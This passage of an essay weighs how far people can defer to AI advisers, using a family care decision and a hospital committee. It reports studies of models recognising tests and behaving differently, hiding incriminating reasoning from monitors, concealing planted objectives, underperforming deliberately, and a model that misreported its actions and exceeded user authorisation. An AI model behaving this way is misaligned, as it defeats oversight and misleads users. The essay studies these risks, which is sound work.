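| The same | 0.71 | 10 |
| Double | 0.87 | 28 |
| Five times | 0.95 | 47 |

The first row might apply if the adviser erred only towards keeping Ruth's father at home, which she could undo next month, while Ruth tended to err towards selling his house. The last row might apply if the adviser kept him at home through a winter he was unlikely to survive there. Ruth therefore needs to know how likely her adviser is to be ill-disposed, and which way such an adviser would probably push her.

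### When a model can recognise a test

Why would an ill-disposed system pass 90% of its tests? One reason is that most tests have nothing to do with its aim. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Suppose an ill-disposed adviser passes 95% of the tests it recognises, just as a well-disposed one would, but only 45% of those it takes for real use. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it passes 90% overall, which is the figure used above. Small changes in recognition then make a large difference:

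| Share of tests recognised | Share of tests passed | Straight passes needed from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 94.5% | 97 |
| 100% | 95% | No number is enough |

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of those questions on which the model took it for a test. In a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the test had the higher score between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

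The models were answering a direct question, so these figures can't go straight into the table as recognition rates. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They admit that this assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested, and an ill-disposed model might have reason to hide what it noticed. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never took a transcript for a test when asked about the motive behind the task, but nearly always did when asked about the task's origin. Much of the test material was short questions and answers, and a model that recognizes those as tests might still take a long, rambling account like Ruth's at face value.

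A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. Models sometimes remark that they are being tested, and according to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. They also cite experiments in which researchers adjusted a model's internal signal of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed, so the signal does affect how some models behave. The effect could be for the worse. A model that treats a test as a game without consequences might behave worse than it would in real use, so a well-disposed system could fail. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

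*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a formal version of the table's last row. If two systems with different dispositions are equally likely to produce any given set of test results, no rule for reading the results can tell them apart, even if they would behave quite differently outside the test. A model that can detect some sign of testing can belong to such a pair. Santos-Grueiro showed that this can happen in practice by using ordinary training to make a small open model behave well when the context plainly indicated a test and differently when it only implied one.

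An adviser can do well on tests and badly in use without any scheming. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a system that changes its behavior to serve an aim from one that merely learned habits suited to the tidy format of tests, and points out that the two look the same during the test. An adviser might handle every three-sentence dilemma sensibly and still give Ruth bad advice about her four pages, whether or not it was concealing anything.

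The proof applies only when the results would be the same, so developers can avoid it by making tests harder to recognise. They can also study real use, with users' permission, since real use is not a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for faults such as deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators need access to what happens inside a model, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests of behaviour alone.

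### A fault that testing found

Tests can still catch problems before a model is released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. Its competence therefore improved while something close to good will declined, and a buyer who assessed only competence would have missed the decline.

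A failure counts for much more than a pass in the calculation, and OpenAI acted accordingly, at some commercial cost. The episode is also evidence that its tests catch some faulty systems. But we can't tell from it how many faults they miss, because faults that never appear in testing go unreported. The tests also concerned a model doing work on a user's behalf, and nobody has reported an equivalent result for a model that gives families slanted advice.

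### What stated reasoning reveals

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the adviser's reasoning dwelt on what a home-care company would earn from Ruth's father, she would have all the evidence she needed of ill will. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of good will, and its strength depends on how often an ill-disposed adviser would give itself away. If an ill-disposed adviser would do so half the time and a well-disposed one never looks suspicious, clean reasoning doubles the odds that the adviser is well-disposed, raising Ruth's probability from 0.6 to 0.75. If an ill-disposed adviser would give itself away only one time in ten, clean reasoning raises that probability to only about 0.63.

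Researchers often check a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer, in a question. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced it, and reasoning that never mentioned the hint was unfaithful because it left out a cause of the answer. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 study of such checks, describes earlier research that found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings, without planted hints. It also reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on arithmetic does not carry over to advice about fathers.

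Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes of model behaviour that they had not planted themselves. They had an AI investigator read a model's responses, pick out something unexpected, and edit the prompt to find out what had produced it. In one case, a model had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. In models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose causes a reader could not easily have predicted from the reasoning, and some where the reasoning was misleading.

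The facsimile problem also affects stated reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that if a model can produce a fluent moral justification that has no causal connection to its answer, grading the justification may not measure what graders think it does. This warning applies to *MoReBench*, which tested whether reasoning affects models' choices. It reused its experts' arguments to compare what models chose after their own reasoning, after expert reasoning that supported their choice, and after expert reasoning against it. The reasoning could change the choice, and *MoReBench* concludes that stated reasoning is "moderately faithful" in moral cases.

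That is useful counter-evidence, because it suggests that the reasoning affects the verdict. But other things can influence an adviser too. A model that leans towards whatever the user seems to want, for example, could follow a written argument faithfully but have chosen that argument because of the leaning. The check with expert reasoning would not reveal this, since the experts had chosen the arguments.

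Ruth can run a small version of the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. If the adviser tells her that her father's settled wish decided the matter, she can rewrite her account so that he has changed his mind every few weeks, and ask again in a new conversation. If the verdict is just as firm, the wish probably didn't decide it. Answers vary by chance, so she should repeat each version several times; Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each prompt. They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. An adviser with that skill could tell Ruth more reliably which facts its verdict depends on, although training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

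Stated reasoning may also be becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text.

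More encouragingly, the same overview reports that Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Both findings could be true of a model that behaves better but would be harder to catch if it misbehaved. They affect the calculation in opposite ways. Fewer warnings are a reason to think better of the model, provided the monitors can detect as much as before, but each clean piece of reasoning is weaker evidence than it was. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

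New designs could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at the technique, known as looped transformers. They feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

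### Moral concepts inside a model

If an adviser's words are an uncertain guide to what drives its verdicts, an obvious alternative is to look at the calculation itself. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for 14 open models. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these they collected about 200 short scenarios, such as one involving cruelty for care, and recorded the numbers inside the model as it read them. They averaged these numbers and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

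direction for care = average activity for care scenarios − average activity for the others.

The result is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. By this measure, a text is more related to care the further it moves the model's state in that direction.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions meant anything outside the scenarios by trying them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In every model they examined before fine-tuning, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the rest, though in the weakest cases only a little better than chance. The models had therefore acquired these concepts just by learning to predict text, and further training rearranged them. Some concepts also had finer parts, such as care, which in one model divided into features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

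Yu and colleagues added a direction for a moral concern to a model's internal state while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted as expected, roughly in proportion to the amount added. They take these results as evidence that models have structured moral concepts and do not merely mimic moral language.

Finding a representation of care in an adviser is good evidence about its concepts but weak evidence about its motives. A con artist needs an excellent grasp of what frightens a widow, and the home-care company's adviser could not play on Ruth's guilt without representing it. Well-disposed and ill-disposed advisers would both represent care, so finding the representation hardly changes the odds that an adviser is well-disposed, though failing to find it would be worrying. The questionnaire experiment shows that manipulating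 the representation can affect answers, but not that concern for Ruth's father produces the verdict about him when nobody intervenes.

To learn about an adviser's motive, researchers would have to show which representations its verdicts depend on, and that the verdicts depend on those representations in the right way. For example, the representation of the father's suffering should affect the verdict whether or not Ruth wants to hear about it, and any representation of her approval should have no effect. Researchers would also have to show this across many cases, including ones that look like real use.

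Current tools for reading a model's internal activity are some way from verifying its competence or good will. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The predictor could also use one of three such tools. None of them improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied, or with predictors from three different companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. With the tool that describes internal states in ordinary language, the cause appeared explicitly in the output for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

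The link is what Ruth would need, since she can see for herself that the adviser considered both her father's falls and her own exhaustion. The result does not rule out better methods. The researchers let the tools read the models' internal activity but not alter it, and altering it can show what causes what. Both main models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

However, internal inspection can reveal what a model does not say. Heidari and colleagues found that all six open models they examined had an internal signal that distinguished tests from real conversations. Yet when they gave the models 1,000 test prompts three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's responses contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The strength of the signal was also almost useless for predicting which responses would mention testing. An evaluator who read only the responses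 would have concluded that the models had not noticed the tests. The signal might partly reflect other differences between test questions and ordinary chat, but evaluators can at least use it to identify where a model's failure to mention testing is poor evidence that it noticed nothing.

### Audits for hidden aims

In an alignment audit, investigators question a model, read what it writes, and sometimes examine its internal activity to find aims or habits that its developer did not intend. The investigators' skill is hard to judge because nobody knows what there was to find. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues solved this by planting a fault themselves. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring and to conceal that objective, then gave it to four teams that did not know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports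 that three of the teams found it.

The experiment showed that an audit can uncover a model's hidden aim. But it involved one model and four teams, and the same people could not repeat it once they knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a later exercise in which investigators with access only to models' outputs could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. Its designers made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in copies of one open model in four different ways. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. Several of the behaviours would matter to Ruth, such as deferring to users even when they are wrong, trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and being loyal to an outside interest. The investigator talked to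 each model at length, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and succeeded if any guess was right.

It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with conversation alone. The best additional tool, which collected varied samples of the model's writing, raised this to 58%. Success depended greatly on how the designers had trained the model. The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models but hindered it with others.

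The investigator reliably detected open flattery, but using conversation alone, it identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. Adding summaries of conversations run by another automated tool raised that to 41 of 64. With the same summaries, however, it found a different behaviour, a concealed concern for animals, in 37 attempts instead of 60, apparently because the extra material distracted it. An audit can therefore easily miss the kind of sycophancy most likely to mislead Ruth.

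A clean audit can still provide more evidence than many ordinary tests. Suppose an audit finds the fault in an ill-disposed system 58% of the time and never flags a well-disposed one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the system is well-disposed by 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, as much as sixteen of the passes in the first table. This raises Ruth's probability that the system is well-disposed from 0.6 to 0.78. If the audit finds the fault only 22.2% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and raises her probability to 0.66, which is still below the threshold.

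These figures are generous, because the investigator in *AuditBench* knew that a behaviour had been planted and had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong. An auditor who makes ten accusations against every model will sometimes be right, but nobody can learn much from the accusations. *AuditBench* adds that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues' results support this worry, since the tools they found useless for predicting natural behaviour had helped in earlier experiments with planted faults. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one, or a team of people with more time, might do better.

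### Hidden motives in people

Nobody can inspect a human adviser's motives either. Suppose Ruth also asks her cousin Helen, a retired nurse, who tells Ruth to move her father. Helen may be thinking of his safety, or of his house, which she has always wanted to buy. Ruth will probably have a fair idea of how far to trust Helen, even though Helen has never taken a test.

Much of the difference comes from the starting figure. Ruth has known hundreds of people, and she has some sense of how often a relative like Helen would put a house before an old man's safety. She has no such experience of AI advisers whose dispositions eventually became known, so the 0.6 in the calculation was an assumption. Someone who starts at 0.3 needs 33 straight passes to reach the threshold, while someone who starts at 0.75 needs none. Two careful people could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to defer after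 reading the same test results.

Ruth's similarity to Helen helps her set that starting figure. Helen has the same kind of body and feelings as Ruth, so when Helen's voice shakes as she talks about the kitchen floor, Ruth knows from her own case what that usually means. People also find it fairly hard to fake signs of concern for a whole evening. A language model learned its words of concern from human writing and can easily produce them whatever its disposition, so they should hardly change the odds that it is concerned. People and models share the moral concepts that Yu and colleagues found, but Ruth needs to know whether the model has concern.

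Ruth also has evidence from knowing Helen for a long time. For years she saw Helen drive two hours every Sunday to visit her mother, when Helen had no idea that anyone would later judge her by it. A selfish person would seldom do that, so it counts heavily in Helen's favour. The nearest equivalent for an AI adviser is its record in real use. That record is far larger than any person's, but an adviser gives up nothing by advising well. The record also covers only one model, and developers often replace their models. A successor can behave worse than the model before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

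AI advisers can acquire something like a reputation, because millions of people use the same adviser and can compare their experiences. This works well for faults that a single user can see. For example, the public soon noticed the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. But if an AI told slightly too many families to keep an elderly relative at home, each family would see one plausible answer, and only someone with access to thousands of conversations could find the pattern.

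Sanctions carry over least well to the AI adviser itself. Helen would lose her cousin's friendship if Ruth found out about the house, and a doctor who betrayed a patient could lose the right to practise. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model, but nobody knows whether that prospect makes any model advise better. Retraining a model on tests it failed may also teach it to pass them without correcting the underlying fault, which would make later passes weaker evidence that the model is sound. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can still give the developer a reason to look for faults, as long as it expects somebody else to find the ones it misses.

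In some ways a machine is easier to investigate than a person. Ruth can change the details of a question and ask a model again without the first version influencing its answer, whereas Helen would remember it. The developer of a commercial model, or people it gives access, can also examine the model's internal activity as it answers, which nobody can do with Helen's thoughts. Ruth has to take an auditor's word for this deeper evidence, but she can judge an auditor's motives as she would anyone else's, starting with who pays them.

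## How much to hand over, and who may hand it over

However carefully Ruth tests her adviser, she will probably end up thinking it fairly likely, but far from certain, that it is competent and well disposed. She can still defer to it a little or a lot by limiting what it decides, so her uncertainty doesn't force her to choose between following it in everything and ignoring it.

### Ways to limit deference

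She can start by limiting which questions she defers on. She might let the adviser settle how dangerous the stairs are, and decide for herself how much danger her father may accept to stay in his house. A verdict usually mixes the two questions, so she would have to ask about the stairs separately.

She can also choose how binding the adviser's verdict is. At the weakest level, she only thinks again when she disagrees with it. More strictly, she could follow it unless she can name something the adviser didn't know, or resolve in advance to follow it whatever it is. The committee has more options, such as adopting the adviser's ranking unless two thirds of the members vote to change it. Binding rules can be useful even to people who judge well. If one of the five patients is a member's brother, a ranking that the committee can't easily set aside protects the other four.

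Ruth can often choose a version of a decision that she could undo. She could leave her father at home for a month, with a night carer and an alarm round his neck, and then reconsider. If the adviser had told her to move him, she could have booked a short stay in the care home and kept his house. He might still fall during the month at home, or lose heart in the care home, but selling the house would be much harder to reverse.

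Finally, some arrangements are harder to end than others. Ruth can simply stop asking. A committee that has adopted the adviser's rankings for three years can vote to stop, but it may find that none of its members still knows how to rank patients. This is the moral deskilling that Landes and colleagues fear. Mosaic's *Will Jewish Tradition Adapt to AI?* (2024) raises a similar worry about religious law, that people who only ask an AI for rulings will not develop the intuitions to settle new borderline cases.

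### The same evidence in two cases

Suppose Ruth and the committee use the same adviser and have seen the same tests, which leave them 75% confident that it is well disposed. On the illustrative figures used earlier for the deferral threshold, they would be right about 72.5% of the time if they followed its advice. Ruth has hardly slept and might be right 60% of the time on her own. The committee has several rested members who correct each other, so it might be right 80% of the time. The same evidence about the adviser therefore gives Ruth a reason to defer and the committee a reason not to.

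High stakes, such as the risk that a patient will die without the drug, are a reason to want the better judge, whoever that is. They don't mean the committee should be slower to defer, because the death would be just as final if the committee had made the mistake unaided. Reversibility does matter, because someone who can undo a decision can try the adviser's verdict and learn from the result, so she needs less evidence beforehand. After a month at home, Ruth will know whether her father let the carer in and how often he nearly fell. The committee learns much less from its decisions, and learns it too late to help the patients who went without the drug.

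The committee should also consider who would be harmed by the adviser's mistakes. If the committee's own mistakes follow no pattern, they harm different patients each time. An adviser that undervalues life with a disability would make the same mistake in every shortage, harming the same group.

The committee can check hundreds of the adviser's past prognoses against what happened, so it might reasonably keep those estimates even if a doctor has a hunch that they're wrong. Ruth has good reason to defer to the adviser about the next month, but much less reason to sell the house just because the adviser recommends it.

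### Deferring to AI about the future of AI

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, Redwood Research, February 2026) considers deference on a far larger scale, where AI systems do virtually all the work of developing better successors, handling outside dangers such as reckless rivals, and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny expect competition to push developers towards this as people become too slow to keep up. They would much rather have more time for safety research, but if a developer is badly rushed, they think its best remaining option is probably to defer fully to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. They expect weaker systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, meaning pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others.

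They also think deference comes in degrees. A developer could defer on some tasks but not others, or leave strategy to people until a later system is good enough at it.

Greenblatt and Stastny's baseline for alignment is that the situation should be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers were doing the work. The AI systems must be corrigible, meaning that they let the people in charge correct them or shut them down. They must not seek power for themselves, and they must serve people's interests faithfully even in huge, open-ended projects whose results nobody can check. They should also still endorse these aims after long reflection. These traits have to last because Greenblatt and Stastny imagine thousands of copies or more working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, so each copy might do a decade or two of thinking.

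They suggest that the systems' capabilities should roughly match those of top human experts in safety research, philosophical work and strategy. They put particular weight on good judgement where feedback is poor, which Ruth also needs. Developers may neglect this kind of judgement, because customers soon complain about code that doesn't run but may never find out that they got bad advice on a question that looks unanswerable.

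Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several ways to test for such judgement. Researchers could choose a well-understood field, keep the relevant discoveries out of a system's training data, and see whether it can make similar progress. They could also compare its work with unpublished conceptual research, or train systems under deliberately weak supervision and assess them under stronger supervision. If the weakly supervised systems behave noticeably worse, developers should expect trouble on tasks that nobody can supervise well.

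These methods would give developers more evidence than Ruth has, but developers would still face her difficulty. Greenblatt and Stastny concede that in philosophy no amount of extra effort yields a highly accurate answer to test against. A developer that trains and tests a system on human judgement may therefore get one that reproduces human mistakes. Greenblatt and Stastny hope that varying the supervision would give some sign of this.

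They also assume that somebody has dealt separately with scheming and with anything else that could make tests badly misleading, such as a system behaving differently because it recognises a test. This is a very large assumption, because a learned system's disposition is so hard to verify. They acknowledge that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk would probably come from scheming. Their proposal is best read as an account of what else developers would need once they had solved that problem.

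### Whether early advisers would improve later ones

Under this proposal, the first systems need not be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent. Greenblatt and Stastny call this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. They are fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to reach. They guess that, given a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over rivals.

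Long-run safety depends heavily on continued improvement. If each generation has a 2% chance of producing a successor that goes wrong, the chance that none has gone wrong after 20 generations is about 67%. If each sound generation instead halves the risk for the next, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the chance that none ever goes wrong is about 96%.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* gives a reason for optimism about a series of AIs in which each builds the next. It describes a hypothetical AI that simulates a particular researcher working for three months. That AI builds a simulation able to work for six months, which builds one able to work for twelve, and so on up to decades. Because each change is small, each version mostly has to check whether the next is only pretending to be aligned.

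The argument seems stronger for technical skill than for values. A system that writes faulty code can find out when the program crashes, but a system that is slightly wrong about people's interests would judge its successors by the same wrong standard, and might count one that shared its mistake as an improvement. Nguyen described this danger for people who choose moral advisers by a flawed standard. Taking small steps doesn't prevent it, since each generation could approve of the next while moving further from what people would want.

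This is one reason for people to keep deciding some questions themselves. Greenblatt and Stastny want people to stay in control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The systems would deal with urgent dangers and keep those choices open.

However, value questions would come up well before the long run. In one of Greenblatt and Stastny's examples, a system lobbying a government for safer policies has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, and whether the limit changes if a rival system is using extremely persuasive methods. They also acknowledge that extending a concept such as manipulation to much more capable systems may involve a value judgement. By the time people decided how the Earth should be governed, the systems might have settled thousands of smaller questions that affected which options were left. Greenblatt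 and Stastny want the systems to ask for guidance, but the systems would have to recognise which questions called for it.

The arrangement might also be hard to end. The systems' job would include monitoring how well deference was going and bringing people back into the decisions if that seemed better. A corrigible system would let people stop it at any time, but people who no longer followed the work would depend on the system to tell them when to stop it.

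### Objections to handing over early

Greenblatt and Stastny think expert-level judgement would probably be enough, even though experts on AI risk disagree sharply with each other. They suggest that developers could combine several experts' ways of reasoning. A reader objected that the experts don't do this themselves. Each acts on his or her own view, for example by helping an AI company or trying to hinder it, and a system modelled on them might inherit the same bias. The reply was that the estimate had already allowed for such biases, though companies might prefer their own way of reasoning to a mixture. Greenblatt and Stastny also point out that human researchers would face the same disagreements if they did the work. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather rely on those researchers, but it doesn't show that the researchers' judgement is good enough.

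Another reader hoped that people could keep the broad planning and defer mainly on carrying it out. Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that this would lower the requirements much, because the delegated work would still involve many choices that nobody could check. People would keep a veto over the general direction, which is worth having, but they would need systems nearly as trustworthy as if they had handed over the planning too.

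Handing over early also gives up other chances to avoid catastrophe. If a developer waits, governments might intervene, rivals might agree to slow down, or a dangerous competitor might fail on its own. A catastrophe in the first month removes those possibilities, so it is worse than the same catastrophe six months later. Delay is also risky if a less careful rival is catching up. The proposal is meant for developers in that position, but developers have an obvious motive to believe they are in it.

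Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether people must understand how philosophy makes progress before they can trust AI answers to crucial questions about the long-run future. It also considers whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI systems will be able to do technical work long before their judgement about that work deserves deference. According to a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai would prefer a pause in AI development and efforts to enhance human intelligence.

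Greenblatt's later work is no more reassuring about a rushed handover. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises a plan he co-wrote for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would normally pause once its systems were capable enough to take over the work in principle, spend most of its lead making them fit to defer to, and then hand over deliberately. Even so, Greenblatt and his co-author concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. They also guess that real companies will probably not hand over deliberately, but will keep building more capable systems until people are too slow to follow what is happening, and so end up deferring in practice without having planned to.

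Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the decade before 2040 as one spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and "keeping the whole thing reversible". Greenblatt, the leading advocate of rushed deference, is therefore defending it as the least bad choice in an emergency he would rather avoid.

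### The standing to decide for others

A developer that handed these decisions to AI would be doing so on behalf of many people who had no say. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, explains why good evidence about an adviser may not justify doing this. It can be rational to defer to somebody who has no standing to demand deference. For example, a smoker may reply "Just who do you think you are?" to a passer-by who tells them to stop smoking, even though the advice is sound.

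Adams describes a case in which someone does have that standing. You are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any help, and you find some badly injured hikers. He thinks you must do as she tells you because four conditions hold:

- You already have a duty, here to help the injured, that is weighty enough to override your right to decide for yourself (the duty condition).
- You are more likely to fulfil that duty by following her than by following your own judgement (the precedence condition, which is essentially Raz's test).
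- She understands and accepts responsibility for what she tells you to do (the acceptance condition).
- She is trustworthy enough, given how much you are risking, which requires both competence and commitment to the right reasons (the trustworthiness condition).

If she were mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she would lose her authority. You could still learn something useful from her, but you should examine what she told you before acting on it.

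An AI adviser would have trouble meeting the acceptance condition, since nobody has shown that a model can take responsibility for anything. Ruth can still follow its advice. On Adams's account, advice is an invitation rather than an imposition like a command, so she can accept it from something that has no right to command her, as people do with personal trainers. If she asked the adviser whether she should retire early and resolved to do whatever it told her, the risk would fall mainly on her. She could even make the resolution binding by promising her sister to keep it, because consent can create a new duty.

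But Adams holds that people cannot consent away what they owe to others. The patients never agreed to let an adviser rank them, and their claim to fair treatment is not the committee's to give up. Strong evidence that the adviser ranks patients well would give the committee a reason to use it. It would not give the adviser any standing over the patients, or free the members from answering for the result. (Adams writes about commands, and a ranking tells the pharmacist what to do, not the patients. But the patients are more vulnerable to a bad ranking than the pharmacist is.)

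Adams's remarks on institutions suggest what a legitimate arrangement might look like. An official can have the authority of her office without being personally trustworthy, as long as the institution as a whole is trustworthy and has rules to prevent abuse. Similarly, a hospital might give an adviser a role in ranking patients. Because the adviser cannot accept responsibility, the hospital would have to do so by publishing its reasons, naming people who answer for the decision, and letting families appeal to people who would not simply ask the same adviser again.

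When Ruth decides for her father, her position is between these two. She has legal power over where he lives only if he can no longer decide for himself, and she holds it for his sake. He may also have chosen her because he wanted his daughter's judgement. Adams uses the example of entrusting a baby to a babysitter, who must be competent and committed to the child. By extension, a babysitter should not pass the child to a stranger, even a better-qualified one, without asking the parents. Ruth could ask her father, on one of his better days, whether he minds her consulting an AI and how much say he wants it to have.

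### When people reasonably disagree

The families may also reasonably hold different values, which makes the committee's task harder. One family thinks the drug should go to whoever will gain the most years of life, and another thinks it should go to whoever has waited longest. Even if the adviser is right that years of life matter more, the second family may have no way to see this.

A human committee also imposes values that some families reject, but its members can answer questions and change their minds, and the hospital can replace them. Lay members may also give families some reason to think people like them took part. A committee could keep most of these advantages while using the adviser. It could decide in public how much weight to give years of life, waiting time and infection at work, and then let the adviser apply those weights to the files. If two rankings seemed reasonable,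 the committee could draw lots between them, which would at least give each patient a chance.

If the adviser's weights are better, some patients will die because these procedures let the committee keep its own. The argument from disagreement is therefore strongest where the competing rankings are all reasonable, and much weaker where the adviser has caught a mistake that the members would admit if they saw it, such as counting the same illness against a patient twice.

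### One adviser for everyone

So far the committee has been deciding only for its own hospital. Suppose instead that 100 committees each have to decide whether years of life should count for more than time spent waiting. Each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, while a shared adviser is right with probability 0.9.

| | Each committee decides alone | All follow one adviser |
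|---|---|---|
| Expected number of committees that are wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that most committees are right | More than 99.9% | 90% |
| Chance that every committee is wrong | Practically zero | 10% |

On average, patients do better if every committee defers. But when the committees decide alone, the 30 that are wrong can see that most of the others disagree, which gives them a reason to think again. When all the committees follow the adviser and it is wrong, their agreement makes the mistake look like settled opinion. Even if each committee was right to defer, judged by its own patients alone, the hospitals together would lose their best way of discovering the error.

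The figures overstate how well the independent committees would do, because their members went to similar medical schools and read the same journals, and so can make the same mistakes. Using several AI systems would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and systems trained on much the same text may not. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine thousands of copies, which would have the same problem. They recommend using a variety of systems that monitor each other, and taking precautions against kinds of drift that would affect many systems at once.

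A shared adviser can also make a committee's votes misleading. *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrates the problem with three people. Adam is 0.8 confident in a claim. Beatrice would be 0.4 confident on her own, but she averages her view with Adam's and reports 0.6. Charlie also starts at 0.4, then averages his view with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.6 and gets 0.6. He should have averaged the three original views, which gives about 0.53, because Beatrice's 0.6 already included Adam's opinion and Charlie counted part of it twice.

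If an AI adviser takes Adam's place and several members consult it privately before a meeting, the committee may count its opinion many times and believe it has heard many opinions. The remedy in *In defence of epistemic modesty* is for each person to keep her own view separate from the view she reaches after allowing for everyone else's. The members could write down their own rankings before any of them asks the adviser, and then count its ranking once.
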